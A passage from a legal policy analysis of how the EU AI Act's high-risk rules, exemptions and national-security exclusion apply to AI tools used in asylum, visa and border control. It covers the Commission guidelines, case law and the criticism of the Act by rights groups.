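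Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights, a German litigation group, called the blanket use of personal data disproportionate. She also warned that without stronger transparency rules, applicants and courts might not notice a faulty decision. The AI Act would require authorities to tell applicants about high-risk systems, but only from December 2027, and not about tools that fall outside the high-risk class.

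PRO ASYL, a refugee rights organisation, wanted the ministry's draft withdrawn and called for independent checks of specific tools before authorities use them. Such checks would address a basic weakness of the bill, which authorises whole categories of software before anyone knows how well a particular tool works. The government plans to evaluate the law at least every five years once the tools are in operation, but a faulty tool could affect many decisions between evaluations.

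### Which tools count as high-risk

The European Commission reads "assisting" in 7(c) broadly. It includes early steps, such as analysing interviews or country information, if they are relevant to the decision. It also includes complaints about the assessment itself or about fairness, such as poor interpretation, but not complaints about general service. Under its draft guidelines, the main types of tool would fall into these classes:

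| Tool | Class |
|---|---|
| Estimates an applicant's origin from speech | High-risk |
| Uses phone data to check an applicant's account of their journey | High-risk |
| Extracts all location data from a phone without selecting or judging them | Can be exempt |
| Identifies contradictions relevant to credibility | High-risk |
| Highlights word-for-word differences between statements | Can be exempt |
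| Transcribes, translates or neutrally summarises an interview | Can be exempt |
| Finds patterns in completed cases for quality control | Can be exempt |
| Answers common questions or books appointments | Outside 7(c) |

The two phone tools may differ little in practice, because an officer with a complete map of a phone's movements will probably compare it with the applicant's account. A second-hand phone may contain traces of someone else's journey. The authority also needs a lawful reason to search the phone. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2023 that the BAMF may not analyse refugees' phones without specific cause.

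The Commission treats combined modules as one system, so the BAMF could exempt a transcription function only if it was a separate product from any tool that flagged doubtful passages.

Germany's planned internet matching would probably be high-risk if it used AI, because it would test an applicant's evidence. But the government describes it as a simple comparison of data, and a program that only followed fixed rules would fall outside the AI Act.

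The monitoring software is harder to classify. The government describes it using the wording of the Act's exemption for finding patterns in past decisions, and the Commission accepts that exemption for quality reports that do not propose outcomes in live cases. But the government also wants the findings to influence how closely officers examine future applications. Software that applied a pattern to a named applicant would be profiling that person, which the bill prohibits and which rules out the exemption. An officer who applied the pattern by hand, using written guidance, would probably not be profiling, because the legal definition requires automated processing, but the applicant could face the same extra scrutiny.

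### Can a summary be neutral?

The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises asylum interviews if the summary is "neutral". The tool would lose the exemption if it adds things the applicant did not say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law. These conditions concern what the tool is meant to do, so a tool intended to produce neutral summaries could be exempt even if its summaries contain serious errors.

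The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts and published the results in 2025. It removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The tool saved officers an average of 23 minutes per case. An officer who reads the whole transcript can correct a bad summary, but much of the time saved probably comes from not having to read it.

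Even a summary without factual errors omits details. If it leaves out a threat that the applicant mentioned once, the officer may never ask about it. The Commission is stricter about software that sorts documents into folders, exempting it only if it omits nothing and does not rank documents by importance. Summarizing an interview necessarily involves omitting details and ranking them by importance. Treating interview summaries as high-risk would therefore be more consistent, at least where officers may rely on them without reading the transcript. The provider would then have to test for omissions and declare the tool's accuracy.

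The argument for the exemption is that people also summarise selectively, and that a backlog harms applicants who wait years for a decision. But the high-risk rules would not stop an authority from using a summary tool that worked well.

### Surveillance at the external border

Point 7(d) covers tools that detect, recognise or identify people. There may be time to correct an error in an asylum case, but a border alert can lead to a search or detention within minutes. The European Commission says these tools are labelled high-risk partly because people have limited opportunity to contest such measures.

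The Commission's examples include surveillance towers, drones and satellite services that detect people near a land border and alert a patrol. They also include systems that track people at sea so that officers can intercept or board a boat, and sensors that find people hidden in vehicles. These systems are high-risk even if they do not identify anyone, regardless of the type of sensor or the location. A system used on the high seas can therefore also be covered.

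Greece's migration ministry uses a system called Centaur in reception centres on the Aegean islands. It combines cameras, drones and motion-analysis software, and sends video and alerts to a control room in Athens, where staff can alert people on site. In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000 over Centaur and Hyperion, a system that controls entry to and exit from the centres. The authority found that the ministry's data protection impact assessments were incomplete and that the ministry had not cooperated sufficiently with the investigation.

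Under the draft guidelines, Centaur would be high-risk if its software detects or tracks individuals and alerts staff to them. It would fall outside 7(d) if it only detected general disturbances, such as a crowd surge or loud noise. This boundary makes some sense, because a crowd alert does not single anyone out. But guards may respond to the crowd with force, so a false alarm could harm people the system never detected individually.

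### Search and rescue

The Commission distinguishes search and rescue, which point 7 excludes, from border control by looking at who receives a system's alerts. Software that detects a dinghy and informs only rescue coordinators is exempt, but it is high-risk if it also prompts border guards to intercept the boat.

Rescue and border control are often hard to separate at sea. A boat may be unsafe and also carry people trying to enter irregularly, and a coastguard vessel may rescue them, then hand them over to border police. The Commission's test is workable if a rescue centre keeps its alerts separate from border control. It is less convincing where one control room directs both, because the provider's description of the system would reveal little about how officers use the alerts.

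The exemption may help rescue services introduce useful tools quickly. It also means that point 7 does not require the provider of a rescue tool to measure how often the tool fails to detect a boat, even though people could die as a result.

Few systems that match 7(d) can use the filter mechanism. The Commission would allow it for software that only stabilises or sharpens video, because that software neither detects people nor prompts a response. A tool that estimates queue length is outside 7(d) as long as it does not detect individuals.

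### When a passport check is high-risk

Point 7(d) excludes the verification of travel documents, so it does not cover software that checks a passport's chip, ink or signature. It also does not cover software that detects morphing, a technique that blends two faces into one photo so that both people can use the passport.

The exclusion does not apply to 7(c), which expressly includes assessing the reliability of evidence. If an asylum office or consulate uses the same software to help decide whether someone is eligible, the Commission treats it as high-risk. In an asylum case, a false forgery alert could make the officer doubt the rest of the applicant's account. The difference in treatment is harder to justify from a traveller's perspective, because a false alert at the border could also lead to refusal of entry.

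Automated gates compare a traveller's face with the photo in the passport and may check that a live person, not a mask or photograph, is in front of the camera. This liveness check does not make the gate high-risk under point 7 if it only protects the comparison from fraud. If the authority also uses it to detect, track or identify people beyond that comparison, the system falls under 7(d) or the biometrics rules in point 1.

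### Why the facial recognition ban stops at passport control

Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. The European Commission's view is that a border crossing point is not a publicly accessible space, but that the street leading to it and a nearby forest normally are. In an airport, the ban applies in the public areas but not where officers check passports.

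This reading follows recital 19 of the Act, which excludes border control areas and prisons. But the recital is not binding, and the Act's definition covers any place accessible to an undetermined number of people, even if entry is subject to conditions. A busy passport hall could arguably fit that definition, so a court might disagree with the Commission. In the Commission's favour, travellers at passport control must identify themselves anyway, so they lose less anonymity than people on a street.

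The ban is also limited to law enforcement, so it would probably not apply to border guards who used live facial recognition in a forest purely for migration control, although the distinction is less clear in countries where irregular entry is a crime. Systems that fall outside the ban for this reason would still be high-risk under point 7(d) or point 1.

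## The exemptions, the national-security exclusion and their critics

The final wording of point 7 is a compromise between three texts. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal that December. On migration, the texts differed mainly as follows:

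| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions or lies at borders | High-risk | High-risk | Ban on inferring emotions | High-risk |
| Checking travel documents | High-risk | Not listed | High-risk | Not listed |
| Detecting people at borders | Not listed | Not listed | High-risk | High-risk |
| Forecasting migration flows | Not listed | Not listed | High-risk | Not listed |
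| Register entries for migration systems | Public | None | Public | Non-public |
| Purposes outside the Act | Military | Military, defence, national security | Military | Military, defence, national security |

Parliament won the entry that became 7(d), while the governments won the national-security exclusion and most of the secrecy they wanted. Police forces had lobbied for such changes. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a Europol document that credits a police network, the European Clearing Board, with "important changes in the Council position", including changes to the duty to publish which systems the police use. The document may exaggerate the network's influence.

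Rights groups had asked for bans. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which began in February 2023, responded to Parliament's final vote of 13 March 2024 with a joint statement by three researchers and 15 organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now. *A dangerous precedent* criticises legislators for refusing to prohibit discriminatory risk assessments in migration, emotion recognition at borders, and predictive tools that help authorities push people back.

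The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, supported part of this argument. According to Statewatch, the Supervisor noted that the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools because of the imbalance of power there, and that the same reason applies to border control, migration and asylum. This reasoning is hard to rebut, since an asylum seeker usually has less freedom to refuse an interview than an employee has to leave a job.

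The coalition also complains that the high-risk list omits forecasting tools, biometric identification systems and fingerprint scanners. It is right about forecasting but mostly wrong about the other two. Point 1 covers remote biometric identification, and 7(d) covers AI that identifies people in migration control, which should include a scanner that searches a database for an unknown person's fingerprints. A scanner that only checks a traveller's fingerprints against those in their passport would normally fall outside both points.

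### A register the public cannot read

Article 49(4) puts the entries for migration, asylum and border systems in a "secure non-public section" of the EU database. Only the Commission and the national supervisors for this field have access. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition argues that this makes it impossible for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI.

Some public scrutiny is possible without a public register. Much of what the public knows about the BAMF's dialect software came from members of parliament and freedom of information requests, and from December 2027 authorities will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their case. But people usually have to suspect that a system exists before they can ask about it, and a public register would remove that obstacle.

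The argument for secrecy is that smugglers could change their routes or methods if they knew what a surveillance system detects and where. Statewatch accepts that police may need to keep details of particular investigations secret, but argues that the public should know what methods the police use.

The limited content of the registration form weakens the case for secrecy. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entries in the non-public section mainly give the names of the provider and the system, the system's purpose and status, and the countries concerned. They leave out its input data, operating logic and instructions for use. Publishing that much about a visa-processing tool would hardly help anyone evade it. The existence alone of a covert surveillance system may be sensitive, but the legislators could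 have allowed authorities to withhold such entries case by case.

A provider that uses the filter mechanism to exempt a migration tool does not have to state in the short-form entry which of the four conditions it relies on. Supervisors can see that the provider considers the tool exempt, but must request the documentation to find out why.

### Confirmation by two people, and urgent use

Under Article 14(5), an authority may not act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Council added this exemption, which was not in the Commission's proposal.

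A second check can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly subjected to further measures. Suppose cameras compare 50,000 travellers a day with a watchlist and wrongly flag one in 1,000, producing 50 false matches. If an officer mistakenly confirms one in ten of these, five innocent people a day face further measures. A second officer who independently made the same proportion of mistakes would reduce this to one person every two days. The benefit would be smaller if the second officer knew the first one's answer, or if two faces were so alike that both officers made the same mistake.

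Governments can argue for the waiver on the grounds that a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night, and that waiting for a second would delay travellers. An authority cannot grant itself the waiver, which must be provided for by law. But the Act does not define "disproportionate", so a national law might waive the second check for large airports as well as remote posts. The general duty of human oversight would still apply.

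Statewatch also criticises Article 46, which allows exceptions from the conformity assessment in urgent cases. A market surveillance authority can let a provider release a system before finishing the assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Law enforcement and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use.

Statewatch's summary extends these exceptions to migration authorities in general, which is only partly correct. An asylum office could benefit from an authorisation, but Article 46 does not let it start using a system without one. Border police might be able to start without one when they act as a law enforcement authority. The supervisor may grant authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. If it refuses a request from an authority that has already started, the authority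 must stop using the system and discard the results.

### The later deadline for EU databases

Article 111(1) gives AI components of the EU's large-scale databases until 31 December 2030 to comply if they are put on the market or into service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Visa Information System, ETIAS and Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints and facial images. The Commission had originally proposed exempting existing components indefinitely, unless a change in the databases' legislation significantly changed the components' design.

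The cut-off no longer fits the rest of the timetable. In the original Act it fell a year after the high-risk rules were due to start, so new database components had an extra year in which to qualify for the long deadline. The Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 but left the cut-off alone, so it now falls four months before the start. The deadline for a database component that is high-risk under point 7 therefore depends on when it enters the market or service:

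- **Before 2 August 2027:** 31 December 2030.
- **From 2 August to 1 December 2027:** probably 2 August 2030, under the general rule for systems intended for public authorities, or earlier if the design changes significantly.
- **From 2 December 2027:** immediately.

The treatment of database components introduced in the four months after the August cut-off is uncertain because the general rule, Article 111(2), excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1". That phrase most naturally means components that meet the cut-off. If it means all database components, those introduced in the gap would have no grace period and would have to comply from December 2027.

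This could affect ETIAS, which still has no launch date. Its AI components will not qualify for the long deadline unless they are placed on the market or put into service before August 2027.

Statewatch calls the rule "a total exemption from the law until 2030", which is accurate for the high-risk requirements but not for the whole Act. The prohibitions in Article 5 already apply to these databases, as does data protection law. Governments can reasonably argue that many national authorities rely on the databases and that changing them takes years. But the deadline is generous, because the EU is still building some of them and could include logging and bias testing more easily now than in 2030.

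### Reactions to the 2026 delay

In November 2025, before the Commission had formally proposed the Digital Omnibus, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions urged it to stop, warning that the package would dismantle protections for people's digital rights. Their objection covered data protection as well as AI and was not specifically about migration.

In migration, the 16-month delay can postpone compliance by almost four years. Under the original timetable, a new visa-scoring tool that entered service in September 2026 would have had to comply immediately. It now has until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The European Union justified the delay by the lack of standards and national supervisors. That is a good reason not to penalise providers for missing technical requirements that no one had settled, but a weaker one for postponing simpler duties, such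 as telling people that an authority uses AI in their case.

The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for systems exempted by the filter, but Parliament and the Council kept this safeguard, as critics wanted. In migration, registration helps only supervisors, because the entries are not public.

### What counts as national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act "where and in so far" as it is placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. The exclusion can therefore cover a private contractor, but it does not cover an intelligence agency's use of AI for other purposes, such as recruiting staff.

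ECNL (2022), a legal advocacy group, complained that a Council draft left unclear whether the military exemption covered systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to states for military use. The final text exempts these systems if military use is their only purpose.

Recital 24, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives two reasons for excluding national security. One is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. The other is the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security activities and the national rules that already govern them. For example, an intelligence service might need to change a system quickly during an investigation without repeating a conformity assessment.

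The EU Court of Justice has not let governments escape EU law simply by invoking national security. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17) and *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and others), decided in October 2020, governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply when they ordered telecoms companies to store customers' data or hand it over for national security. The Court disagreed because the orders required private companies to process data. It described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. It allowed general data retention in response to a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable, but only for a limited time and with effective review by a court or independent body. In April 2022, the Court ruled in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (C-140/20)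 that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security.

Lithuania declared an emergency after large numbers of people crossed from Belarus, and restricted access to asylum. In June 2022, the Court held in *M.A.* (C-72/22 PPU) that a general reference to threats to public order or internal security from mass arrivals did not justify departing from EU asylum law. A government would face similar difficulties if it argued that its border AI was outside the Act because irregular migration as such was a national-security matter.

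In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law on surveillance. That is debatable, because those rulings interpreted an existing privacy directive, and legislators writing a new law can choose to regulate less. The case law is more useful for deciding what the exclusion covers, since "national security" in Article 2(3) is a term of EU law and the Court can reject a government's interpretation of it. Vogiatzoglou also expects the exclusion's effect to be limited by other laws and by the difficulty of separating national from public security.

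### A border camera with two uses

Suppose a company supplies cameras for a land border, with software that detects people and compares their faces with a watchlist. Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose:

- **The company sells the system for border control and counter-terrorism.** The purpose is not exclusively national security, so the company must meet the high-risk requirements. An intelligence service can still use the cameras outside the Act to follow a suspected terrorist, if this use serves only national security.
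- **An intelligence service has the system built for its own national-security work.** The Act does not apply.
- **The service then lends the system to border police for a week to find irregular migrants.** The Act applies to this use. European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025) quotes the relevant part of recital 24, which covers even temporary use for other purposes, including law enforcement and public security. The border police would have to ensure that the system complies.
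- **One control room sends every alert to both.** The use is not exclusively for national security, so the Act should apply.

Counter-terrorism does not always count as national security. The Act makes an exception that lets police use live facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, which would make little sense if all counter-terrorism were outside the Act. Police work against terrorism should therefore normally count as law enforcement, while an intelligence operation may qualify for the national-security exclusion.

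It is less clear whether the Act applies when a Member State gives Frontex data produced by an AI system that is exempt on national-security grounds. Frontex has raised this question, according to Statewatch. Frontex is probably not using the system if it only reads a report the system produced. But if it receives live alerts and sends patrols in response, the system is also being used for border control, and the exclusion should no longer cover that use.

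The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition calls the exclusion "in essence a blanket exemption" for any activity a government deems relevant to national security. As a statement of law, this is contradicted by the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) and by the case law. But the coalition has a point in practice, because Article 2(3) does not require a government to tell anyone when it relies on the exclusion. Excluded systems do not appear even in the non-public register, so a supervisor may never learn that a government has made a doubtful claim to the exclusion. Requiring governments to report the existence of such systems to a security-cleared supervisor would have reduced this problem without making the systems public.

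### Exports and people outside the EU

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition is right that the Act does not stop companies from exporting systems the EU bans. Article 5 prohibits placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but Article 3 defines the first two as supply within the EU. A European company could therefore develop a prohibited crime-prediction tool and sell it only to a foreign police force. The ban should still apply if the company operated the tool from the EU on the client's behalf, because Article 2 covers deployers established in the EU. It could also apply if someone used the tool's output in the EU.

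The coalition cites Amnesty International's research on sales of European surveillance technology to China as evidence of the danger. Exports arguably belong in export law, since the AI Act regulates the EU's internal market. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods (2021/821) can require a licence for tools designed for covert digital surveillance if they may be used for repression, but it only partly closes the gap because it does not cover every practice that Article 5 prohibits.

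Statewatch also concludes that the Act does not protect visa applicants and others abroad, because it applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union". This goes too far, because a consulate's visa tool must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, which benefit applicants wherever they live. But someone refused a visa in Lagos may have no right under the Act that they can invoke themselves, such as the right to an explanation under Article 86. Statewatch acknowledges that data protection law or the Charter may fill part of this gap.

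Another exemption, in Article 2(4), covers foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its Member States, if they provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Statewatch warns of "data-laundering", in which an EU police force could send data to Interpol, whose analytical platform does not have to comply with the Act, and use the results at home. The risk is real, particularly since the Act does not specify who judges whether the safeguards are adequate. But the exemption does not cover an EU authority that operates the AI itself, and it does not mention cooperation on migration control.

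### The remaining safeguards

Even where the Act makes exceptions, data protection law generally lets people ask what data an authority holds about them. The Intercept's reporter obtained her iBorderCtrl score this way. Police can delay or restrict their answers, for example to protect an investigation.

The EU Charter applies whenever Member States implement EU law, which includes most asylum, visa and border decisions. A court can annul a refusal if the authority cannot give adequate reasons for it, but the person refused must know enough to bring a case.

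Supervisors can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data, where their tasks require it. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Statewatch fears that migration authorities could block supervisors from sharing what they find, because supervisors must first consult the authority that uses the system. But the wording it quotes requires consultation and does not give the authority a veto.

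A shortage of money may be a greater obstacle. Statewatch cites a 2021 European Data Protection Board survey in which 80% of national data protection authorities did not have enough funding for their existing tasks, before any work on point 7.

These safeguards are weakest in genuine national-security cases. The General Data Protection Regulation also excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the Charter binds Member States only when they implement that law. If an intelligence service misidentifies someone at a border, that person would have to rely mainly on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. He could bring the case because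 he had reason to suspect the police had used the technology, but a traveller stopped after a secret match may have no reason to suspect it.
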